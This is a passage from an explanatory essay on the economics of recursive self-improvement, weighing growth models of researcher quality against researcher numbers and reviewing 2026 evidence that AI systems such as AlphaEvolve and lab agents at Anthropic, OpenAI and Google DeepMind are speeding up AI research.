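The 32% comes from schooling that made ordinary workers more productive and includes no contribution from better researchers. Jones's equation allows schooling to raise researcher quality, but when he applied it to the data, he assumed that quality had not changed, because anyone hired as a researcher already needed a certain level of education. His results therefore support the claim that a single rise in schooling has a temporary effect on growth, but they can't be used to estimate how much researchers improved.

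### When better and more are not the same

Doubling the number of researchers instead of their quality would produce an identical table for the one-off improvement. The equation contains only the product qN, so two ordinary researchers always count the same as one who is twice as good. Economists assumed this equivalence rather than finding it in data.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds it implausible that more researchers can make up for less capable ones in AI research. That assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

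One way to drop the assumption is to move quality outside the penalty for duplicated work:

dA/dt = c × q × N^L × A^p.

With L = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers gives 1.41 times as many discoveries, but doubling their quality gives twice as many. It would take four times as many researchers to match a doubling of quality, and 100 times as many to match a tenfold increase in quality.

Whether quality belongs inside or outside the penalty depends on what makes the researchers better. If the researchers, their experiments and their journals all became twice as fast, they would make the same discoveries in the same order in half the time, including the duplicates. The rate of discovery would double for any value of L, so pure speed belongs outside the penalty. But if better training made everyone notice the same promising idea at once, they would lose part of the gain to duplicated work,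 and that part belongs inside.

Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, told the research institute Epoch AI that he thinks large research projects are hard to divide up because human brains communicate slowly and each person has only a faint idea of how their part fits into the whole. A company that builds AI could make one mind four times as large instead of hiring four employees. A model that applies the usual penalty for adding researchers would then underestimate progress. But Trammell also thinks the usual equation overestimates what adding researchers can achieve. It sets no limit on how much progress enough researchers could make in five minutes, but there is a limit to how much any number of engineers could improve an assembly line in that time.

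Hard problems can also make quality more valuable than numbers. Suppose each of 1,000 researchers has a 0.0001 chance of solving a problem in a given year. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000,

or about 9.5%. With 2,000 researchers it is about 18%. If each researcher had a 0.01 chance instead, 1,000 of them would almost always succeed, and hiring more would add next to nothing.

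Numbers could still make up for quality here, since 100,000 of the weaker researchers would do as well as 1,000 of the better ones. But a fairly small improvement in ability might raise the chance of success a hundredfold. Suppose the problem takes ten insights in a row. Someone with a 40% chance of getting each one has about a 0.01% chance of getting all ten, while someone with a 63% chance at each step has about a 1% chance. And if one step is beyond a researcher's ability, no number of researchers like that will solve the problem.

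Much of this advantage disappears if researchers can share their progress. Once someone publishes the first insight, everyone else can start from the second, and 1,000 people with a 40% chance at each step would get through all ten quickly. The calculation applies only if one researcher has to combine all ten insights before anyone can tell they are valuable. Some research is probably like that, but it is unclear how much.

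### Tasks that AI cannot do

Tadepalli replaces the single quantity qN with a large set of research tasks. AI systems can do some share of the tasks, and people do the rest. AI can improve by learning to do more of the tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability, or by getting more done with the same computers on the tasks it already does, which he calls efficiency. Greater efficiency has the same effect as adding AI researchers.

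Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks, and extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another. People can spend all their time on the remaining 10%, so research can go at most ten times as fast, no matter how many copies of the AI are running. But if AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computers are spread over more tasks, and progress slows because there is too little AI labour. In Tadepalli's model, progress speeds up permanently only if both capability and efficiency improve quickly enough.

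The limit depends heavily on how well one task can substitute for another. With the value Tadepalli prefers, extra work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage on others, and the limit in this example rises from ten times to about 370 times. The model also keeps part of the original assumption, because within each task a better AI is still equivalent to more copies of a worse one.

Trammell doubts that work divides so neatly into tasks. He told Epoch AI about a conversation with Pamela Mishkin, a researcher at OpenAI, who had to explain an argument to him by email and then discuss it on a call. An AI might have written the email faster, but she would then have had to learn the terms it had chosen before the call, so it was quicker to write the email herself. An AI that could do only one of her two tasks would have saved her no time. If much of research is like this, AI could have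 little effect until it can do nearly everything, and then a large effect all at once.

### Kremer's loop through numbers

In the examples so far, researchers become better or more numerous for reasons outside the equation. For most of history, however, discoveries helped determine how many people there were to make further discoveries. Kremer (1993) modeled this loop in *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

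Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population. He also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that population grows until income per person falls back to a fixed level. A better plough therefore leads to a larger population but no lasting rise in income per person.

If P is population, and landowners receive a third of all output, Kremer's equation for output is A × P^(2/3). Output per person is A/P^(1/3), and this can stay constant only if P grows in proportion to A³. Each 1% improvement in technology therefore supports about 3% more people, who then have more ideas. It follows that population should grow faster the larger it gets, with a percentage growth rate proportional to its size. Kremer's data allow a rough check:

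| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per year for each billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45% | 0.62% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41% |

If the model were exactly right, the last column would be constant. It varies by a factor of about three, while population grows by a factor of more than a thousand. This is a good fit for such a simple model, though the early population figures are little more than informed guesses. Kremer also found that, among societies that had no contact with one another, those that started with more people had faster growth in population and technology.

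In this model, people never become better at inventing. Growth sped up for thousands of years, through farming and the beginning of industry, with a feedback loop that worked entirely by increasing the number of people.

The loop broke in the twentieth century. Kremer argues that population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes rise when technology improves quickly, and that people have fewer children once their income passes a certain level. New ideas continued to make people richer, but they no longer led to as many new inventors.

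Kremer's simplest version has p = 1, which means that ideas don't get harder to find, whereas Bloom and colleagues found −2.1 for the last century. Trammell told Epoch AI that he used to take this contrast as a sign that ideas were getting harder to find at an increasing rate, but that he now thinks the two figures measure different things. Kremer's data show how many people technology could support, while modern growth consists mainly of new and better goods. Trammell also mentioned James Bessen and a co-author, who argue that companies' research increasingly replaces other companies' products instead of adding to total output. If they are right, part of the apparent decline in research productivity has a cause other than ideas getting harder to find.

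### When discoveries improve the discoverers

To describe the loop that Yudkowsky had in mind, suppose that the quality of researchers depends on what they have already discovered, so that q = A^s. The exponent s is the percentage by which researchers improve when knowledge grows by 1%. Substituting this into the original equation gives

dA/dt = c × N^L × A^(p + Ls).

If the number of researchers is fixed, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(p + Ls − 1). It falls as knowledge accumulates if p + Ls is below 1, and stays constant if p + Ls is exactly 1. If p + Ls is above 1, each gain makes the next percentage gain come faster, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. The condition for explosive growth is therefore

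p + Ls > 1.

This gives feedback strength an exact threshold, like the one in the Chicago reactor. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a more general form of the same condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They multiply the strengths of the links along each feedback loop, add up the results, and check whether the total is more than 1.

Rearranging the condition gives s > (1 − p)/L. The right-hand side is the ratio Bloom and colleagues estimated, so s must exceed about 3.1. The amount of duplication makes no difference because it affects both sides of the comparison. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that L is 0.75 and 1 − p is 2.4, which gives a threshold of 3.2.

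Duplication does matter if the penalty for it doesn't apply to researcher quality. The condition is then p + s > 1, so with the same figures s would only have to exceed 2.4. If L were 0.5 and the ratio still 3.1, s would have to exceed about 1.6. A feedback loop would then be considerably easier to sustain through better researchers than through more researchers.

A value of 3.1 would require every doubling of knowledge to make researchers about 8.6 times as good. At a growth rate of 1.4% a year, knowledge doubles in about 50 years, and nothing in the history of schools or scientific methods suggests that researchers improve that fast.

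The estimate already includes the effect of these earlier improvements. Bloom and colleagues assume constant researcher quality, so any improvement in researchers makes ideas look easier to find than they are. If researchers had been improving by 1% a year, the true ratio would be 3.8, and the human loop would have an s of about 0.7. If the human loop continues, AI would still have to fill the same gap of 3.1.

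### Just above and just below the threshold

Passing the threshold doesn't by itself make growth fast. With a fixed number of researchers, the equation reaches infinity after

1 / ((p + Ls − 1) × the current growth rate)

years. At a growth rate of 1.4% and with L = 1, this takes about 700 years if s is 3.2, about 80 years if s is 4, and about 25 years if s is 6. Long before any of these dates, the economy would presumably run into some limit that the equation leaves out.

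Growth can still be fast below the threshold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a decade in which the effective number of AI researchers grows fivefold every year. Technology would then improve about 50-fold, progress that would otherwise take more than 300 years. The calculation uses the ordinary equation and only requires research input to grow very fast. Growth would slow again once the number of researchers stopped rising so quickly.

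AI could also revive Kremer's loop, since people can pay for more copies of an AI system without waiting for anyone to have children. If the number of researchers grows as A^m, the condition becomes

p + L(s + m) > 1.

In growth models, the effects of better researchers and more researchers add together, so AI could bring explosive growth without becoming more intelligent than people. In Kremer's model, m was about 3, based on land's share of output being a third. With L = 1 and the modern estimate of −2.1 for p, that loop would have been just below the threshold, at 0.9. But Kremer called a third a generous estimate. If land's share were a quarter, m would be 4 and the loop would be well above the threshold.

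*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies this reasoning to software. If a software improvement lets the same computers run twice as many copies of an AI, and AI does all the research, then m is 1, and progress accelerates if L is greater than 1 − p. This condition would fail by a wide margin if 1 − p were 3.1, the estimate for the whole economy, and would hold easily if it were 0.2, the estimate for chips. Estimates for AI software, the relevant ones here, fall on both sides of the threshold.

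The chip estimate also lets us test Yudkowsky's Intel example. He guessed that using computers ten years older, and so about 100 times slower, would add only a month to the doubling time. That corresponds to an s of about 0.01, far below the 0.2 required. If the engineers were software running on their own chips, s would be about 1. Each doubling would then take about 57% as long as the one before it, instead of half as Yudkowsky assumed, so harder ideas would only lengthen the whole infinite series from three years to three and a half.

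All these calculations treat the exponents as constant, which they probably aren't. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of AI development than others, which could produce a growth spurt that later fades. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45%. Another tenfold improvement saves only 4.5% of the original total, and no improvement to that process can save more than half.

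## What does the evidence say about researcher quality against researcher numbers?

Most growth models assume that more researchers can make up for lower quality. Human researchers differ so much in output that they offer a partial test of this assumption. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted papers by chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers fell roughly as 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 had two, 11 had three and one had ten.

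Much smaller differences in ability could produce such lopsided output. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley listed eight skills needed to publish a paper, such as finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop and write it up. If the skills multiply, someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of them will publish about 26 times as much (1.5^8).

Early luck can also lead to more funding later. Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt studied young Dutch scientists who applied for the same grants. Those who scored just above the cutoff received more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as those just below it, although reviewers had rated them almost equally. Output therefore reflects resources as well as ability. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) notes that economists have struggled to estimate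 how much more each researcher would produce with a little more money.

A 2026 paper on American economists, *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?*, followed people who had applied for a PhD at MIT. The admissions committee's ranking strongly predicted their later success, so some of the differences between them were visible before they had done much research. But graduates of the top eight schools still published 60–75% more, weighted by impact, than similarly ranked graduates of other American schools. Better training or contacts could explain this, though the other top schools may also have noticed strengths that MIT missed.

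### Olympiad scores

Measuring ability before a career starts avoids some of these problems. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) measured it by scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where teenagers attempt the same six problems for up to 42 points. They traced all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 through records of doctorates, papers and prizes.

Among people from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more papers and 4.3% more citations. A difference of 11 points, or one standard deviation, therefore corresponds to about a third more papers and 60% more citations. Points on the hardest problems were the most informative. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten leading departments.

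The fiftyfold figure doesn't mean that gold medallists do fifty times as much mathematics. Only about nine people in the sample won a Fields Medal, and the prize goes to at most four people every four years, so a small lead over the competition can decide who wins. The gradient in papers partly reflects who stayed in the subject, because only 22% of the competitors took a doctorate in mathematics and most of the rest count as having published little or nothing.

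Scores aren't a pure measure of talent either, and Agarwal and Gaule take no position on how much of a score comes from practice. Gaule later worked on a randomised trial of advanced olympiad training. About half of the students offered the course hardly took part, but those who engaged fully gained 0.66 standard deviations. Even so, scores from a few hours of problem-solving at eighteen predict differences in research decades later, within an already exceptional group. *Finding Young Einsteins*, by Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, extends the idea to the science olympiads, which together produce about 1,000 medallists a year, and also finds that medals are a powerful early signal.

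### When a star scientist dies

A sudden death removes a top researcher for reasons unrelated to how the research was going. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) followed the co-authors of 112 eminent academics who died unexpectedly while still active. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and stayed down.

Whole fields reacted differently. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the subfields of 452 leading life scientists who had died with similar subfields whose stars had lived. Papers by the dead scientist's collaborators fell by about 21%, while papers by everyone else rose by about 9%. After five years, this increase had made up for the whole loss. The new work was often important, and the number of these papers among the most cited 1% rose by 38%.

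Hardly any of the stars had controlled who got into the field. In their last five years, only three of the 452 had sat on the main funding agency's review panels, and three more had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to compete with a dominant figure, since the effect was largest where the star had been most eminent.

Stars may still matter, because the counts leave out their own papers and so don't measure what the field lost when those stopped. And most of the newcomers were established scientists, who would presumably have published something elsewhere. But the deaths do suggest that stars add less than their fame implies, since some of the credit would have gone to other people, who stayed away while the star was alive.

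### People who never become inventors

Many able people never enter research. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and three colleagues linked the patents of 1.2 million American inventors to tax records to find their parents' incomes. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes. Among children in New York City, differences in mathematics test scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap between richer and poorer children.

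The children's surroundings seem to explain some of the rest. Those who moved at a young age to an area with many inventors were more likely to become inventors, and tended to invent in the same kind of technology as their new neighbours. Generally better schools would not explain that match in technology. Bell's team calculated that the country would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and people from poorer families invented at the rate of white men from well-off families.

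That number is based on the assumption that the missing inventors would have been as good as the actual ones and would not have displaced them. An eight-year-old's test score is a crude measure of inventive ability. Researchers found only a weak link between Finnish men's scores on an army test of visual reasoning and their chances of becoming inventors.

The olympiad data provide a better check, because they cover people who had already shown similar ability. Agarwal and Gaule found that competitors from low-income countries wrote 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than competitors with the same score from rich countries. They found no sign that the competitors from low-income countries had moved into other academic fields or visible jobs in industry, though some may have done equally valuable work outside mathematics. By their rough calculation, closing the gap for all poorer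 countries would raise the competitors' total output of papers by about 10%. This is far less than a fourfold increase, partly because the calculation leaves out everyone who never reached the olympiad.

### Did the average researcher get worse?

If research attracts the most able people first, expanding it should lower researchers' average ability. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that this has happened in the United States. They found that the share of workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s, and estimated that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017.

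Ekerdt and Wu inferred ability from pay. People who left research for other graduate jobs earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of research are weaker than the average researcher. Pay among researchers and other graduates also became more unequal as both groups expanded, as would be expected if the newcomers were less able. Ekerdt and Wu then fitted a model of career choice to these patterns. In the model, the decline comes mainly from the growth of college education, which enlarged the pool of potential researchers.

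A 49% fall in average ability implies that the new researchers were much less able than the original ones. If the number of researchers had tripled while the population stayed the same, the newcomers would have averaged only about a quarter of the original researchers' ability.

Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how quickly ideas are getting harder to find doesn't account for a decline in researcher quality. A drop of 49% over 57 years is about 1.2% a year, which would lower their ratio of effort growth to knowledge growth from 3.1 to about 2.2. Ekerdt and Wu make a larger correction using their own data. They calculate that long-run growth would be 1.85 times as fast as models without the correction predict, which implies a ratio of about 1.7.

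Ideas would still be getting harder to find, but a feedback loop through better researchers would need to be only a little over half as strong to keep growing. Researcher quality should also stop declining once the share of workers in research levels off, while ideas would keep getting harder to find.

The size of the decline depends on the model's questionable assumption that the mix of abilities in the whole population never changes. Under this assumption, better schooling can't make anyone a better researcher. The model also leaves out the recovery of lost talent, although many women and members of minorities have entered careers since 1960 that used to exclude them. If barriers had kept out people as able as Bell's team suggests, some of the expansion would have happened without lowering researcher quality.

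More direct evidence also points to a decline. In a 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu compared two groups of Americans who had taken the same aptitude test, one born around 1960 and the other in the early 1980s. Scientists and engineers in the later group scored lower, while other workers' scores showed no similar drop. In Denmark, Ufuk Akcigit, Jeremy Pearce and Marta Prato found that the average IQ of new PhD students fell substantially when the government added places after 2002.

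The patent data are harder to interpret. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s got about 43% fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the growing burden of knowledge could explain part of this gap.

A growing profession also contains many beginners, some of whom will soon leave. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical papers, found that more able authors have longer careers, so young researchers are less able on average than older ones. The average researcher in the United States has probably become less able since 1960, but the estimate that average ability has halved comes from a model and could easily be too high.

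### Kasparov against the World

A lower average would matter less if large groups could do what a few exceptional people do. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played over the internet against a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part. They had a day to discuss each move and vote on it, with advice from four strong young players. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

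Yudkowsky, writing for MIRI, concluded that someone a little more talented and practised than the members of a crowd can beat the whole crowd, even though it has thousands of times as much brain tissue. He attributed this to the low bandwidth of speech, which prevents many brains from working as one.

One game is little evidence, and this one also supports the other side. Kasparov later said he had never put as much effort into a game as he did against the World, though few of the voters could have lasted long against him alone. They played that well by following one adviser's recommendations for most of the game, rather than by averaging their opinions. The adviser, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, combined her own analysis with the best ideas from the online forum. The crowd was useful mainly because someone skilled was choosing among its suggestions.

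Chess also puts large groups at a disadvantage because they can play only one move at a time. Scientists can work on thousands of problems at once, and a thousand competent chemists will test far more compounds than one brilliant chemist could.

Small and large teams seem to be good at different things in science. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They called a paper disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the work it had built on. Small teams produced more disruptive work, while large teams were more likely to develop existing ideas. Much of the difference appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it doesn't just reflect who joins which kind of team. However, people may choose large teams for projects that need them, and the measure is sensitive to how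 many references authors list.

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones studied how much each member contributes to a team's success. They found that when researchers with different records write a paper together, its citations tend to be closer to what the less successful partner usually gets. Adding a highly successful researcher to a group of ordinary colleagues therefore isn't enough to bring their joint work up to that researcher's usual level. Growth models that add up everyone's ability leave out this loss.

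### Research taste

Computing power limits how many large experiments an AI laboratory can run, so hiring more people to suggest experiments may help less than choosing better experiments. Forecasters call the skill of choosing experiments "research taste", and some treat it as the main advantage of having better AI researchers rather than more of them.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding, and how long it will then take to become much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Research taste has a large effect on the second forecast. The model assumes that a researcher whose taste is at the 99.9th percentile gets roughly 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher, so a laboratory with median taste would need about 3.7 times as many experiments to match one with taste at that level.

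This gap is modest compared with the differences in how much people publish, but the model extends it beyond the human range. If every three standard deviations multiply the value of an experiment by 3.7, an AI system six standard deviations above the median would choose experiments about 14 times as valuable as the median researcher's, and one nine standard deviations above would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable.

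A reader asked whether anyone could know this. The developers replied that the model sets an upper limit on taste, so the gains eventually shrink. They also cited a survey in which the estimated gain per standard deviation was about the same near the top of the human range as across its upper half. The survey had only 12 responses, and the developers advised taking it with "a huge grain of salt".

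Eli Lifland, one of the developers, put his own estimates into the model and got a 38% chance that better research taste alone would set off accelerating progress, without any growth in computing power. In the middle case, AI took five years to get from automated coding to superintelligence. Lifland's overall estimate, which included factors outside the model, was two years, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's was a year and a half. These figures are informed guesses, and nobody has measured research taste well, even in people.

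Research taste is no easier to measure in AI. One method is to show a model several research proposals and check whether it picks the ones experienced researchers prefer. This works while the model's taste is worse than theirs, but if it became better, the test would count some of the model's best choices as mistakes.

### Beyond the human range

Even perfect data on human researchers might understate what a machine could do. In his MIRI essay, Yudkowsky argues that people differ only slightly in design, because they inherit shuffled versions of the same genes. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Natural selection would rarely favour the combination, so complex abilities have to be nearly universal. Einstein's brain had much the same design as everyone else's, and nobody has had a brain a hundred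 times larger or ten thousand times faster than normal.

This is a good reason not to treat the best human as an upper limit, but it doesn't show how much research would improve if the researcher were more capable than any human. Comparing a top scientist with a median scientist also leaves out most of the variation in human ability, because nearly everyone with a research job has already passed many years of selection.

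Other features of human careers make researcher quality look more valuable than it is. The best-known researchers usually have better students and more money than their rivals, and they get the credit for discoveries that someone else was about to make. If Darwin had died on his voyage, Wallace would still have published natural selection, so part of Darwin's contribution was to present the idea sooner and with more evidence. An AI researcher that reached a result six months before human teams would look brilliant even though it had advanced the field by only that much.

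The gain from choosing experiments well is also limited. If one in ten of a laboratory's proposed experiments is useful, and all cost the same, a perfect judge will get ten times as many useful results per experiment as someone who picks at random. After that, the laboratory can improve only by running experiments faster or proposing better ones.

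## Is AI already improving the minds that do AI research?

AI systems now help laboratories run experiments faster, and sometimes propose the experiments. They also help train their own successors, so part of the loop that Yudkowsky described in 2008 is already running. The loop's strength is hard to judge, because much of the evidence comes from the companies that build these systems and covers coding better than research.

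### One round of AI development

Suppose a team wants its next model to be better at finding bugs in programs. A researcher describes an idea to an agent, a model that can use a computer and work through many steps by itself. The agent writes the code for a small experiment, runs it, restarts it if it crashes and plots the results. If the idea works on a small model, the team tries it on larger ones. People then decide whether to use it in the main training run, which can take months.

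Models also produce some of the training data. A model might write a thousand programming problems and attempt each many times. A computer runs the attempts to see which work, and reinforcement learning makes the new model more likely to do what the successful attempts did. If an answer can't be checked this way, as with an essay, another model can grade it. When the new model is ready, the team uses it for the next round.

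Only some of these contributions make a better improver:

| What the AI contributes | What the laboratory gains | Tools, numbers or quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Code for experiments, repairs after crashes | People test their ideas sooner | Tools |
| Better instructions and software around an unchanged model | The model makes fuller use of the abilities it has | Tools |
| Faster software for running models | The same chips run more copies, or faster ones | Numbers, or quality if each copy is faster |
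| Cheaper training | The same chips can train a more capable model | Quality |
| Better training data and grading | The next model learns more from its training | Quality |

Even the last two improve the improver only if the new model is better at AI research. A model that is only more polite to customers, for example, won't find the next training method any sooner.

The rounds also differ greatly in length. Forethought's examples range from seconds, for redesigning the software around a model, to decades, for developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines. The shortest rounds probably stop producing gains quickly, because repeatedly rewriting the software around a model leaves the model itself unchanged.

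### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that had completed the loop in a small way (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). A user supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini models suggest changes, and AlphaEvolve runs each new version, scores it and keeps the promising ones as starting points for further changes. The process resembles natural selection, except that a language model proposes the mutations.

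One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up the training of Gemini itself. Training involves multiplying huge tables of numbers, which software has to cut into blocks that suit the chip. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the blocks, which made the multiplication 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, recovering about 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

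So a model had helped make its successor cheaper to train, but the gain was small. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a 1% saving is worth about three and a half days of ordinary progress. Novikov's team called the gains moderate and said that each round of feedback took months.

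The saving also does little to help AlphaEvolve find the next one. Once the blocks are a good size, resizing them again gains little, so AlphaEvolve needs a different problem that a computer can score.

### How much of the work does AI do?

By 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). Daily code output per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

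A 45-fold increase in code can produce a much smaller increase in research. Kwa, a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, analysed an earlier Anthropic figure, an eightfold increase in code per contributor over the 2021–2024 average (Kwa 2026). He assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and that the same percentage increase in coding or in other work would raise output equally. Under these assumptions, an eightfold increase in code alone multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

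The calculation treats every line of code as equally useful, but AI tends to write longer programs. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If the true figure is 1.8, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and the gain in output falls to 2.1 times. People also ask AI for code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Applying the same formula to the newer figure of 45 would give a gain of 6.7, but line counts become a worse measure of research as code gets easier to produce.

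Researchers' own estimates are also an imperfect measure of how much AI helps them. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey on AI tools typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even the lower figures. In its trial of experienced programmers in early 2025, participants thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may still misjudge how much they help.

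OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts hours and tasks as well as code. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used over $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. Fewer colleagues came to teams' office hours for help with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI concluded that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

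The agents still needed supervision. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. By August, AI had mostly taken over building and running experiments at OpenAI, while people still made most of the decisions about which ones were worthwhile.

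### Is AI progress speeding up?

If AI substantially helps research, models should be improving faster than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to test this. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

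Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included models from all developers gave 1.4.

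According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If they are right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of twice.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's public estimate was slightly lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same document that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),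 METR therefore considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

Some of the acceleration may instead be due to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up since 2023, apparently because of these models. They brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. People developed that approach, so this speed-up is not evidence that AI had become a better researcher. But the first reasoning models came out in 2024, within the period METR used for comparison, so they probably don't account for all of the later acceleration at Anthropic.

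Google DeepMind, by contrast, found that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment.

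In late November, though, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). He may have been describing newer work or using a broader definition. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements and because an AI company has little to gain from understating how useful its models are.

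Anthropic and Google may also differ. Even so, AI is probably speeding up AI progress in at least one leading laboratory, by a factor somewhere between slightly above one and about three.

### Faster researchers or more of them?

A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger gain for the researchers. Models improve because companies train them on more chips and because researchers find better methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if the number of chips grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic.

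Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power doesn't change, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so progressing two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. The agreement is suggestive, but the staff could be overestimating, and Cotra's estimate depends on her assumption that labour and computing power matter equally.

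She stresses that this does more than hiring nine more people for every researcher would, because a team of ten gets less than ten times as much done as one person. It is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. Speed counts as researcher quality, so on her account AI has already made human researchers much better. But it has done so by giving them faster helpers, and their own judgement may not have improved at all.

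### Work that computers cannot grade

AI's progress is clearest on tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a success rate of 50%. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, had measured horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and found that horizons doubled about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

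A model can have a long time horizon without being a good researcher. Forethought points out that the horizon could even become infinite without the model being as intelligent as a person, because that would only mean that the model never fails at the kinds of task in the test. Those tasks might not require it to learn from a few examples or to have an original idea.

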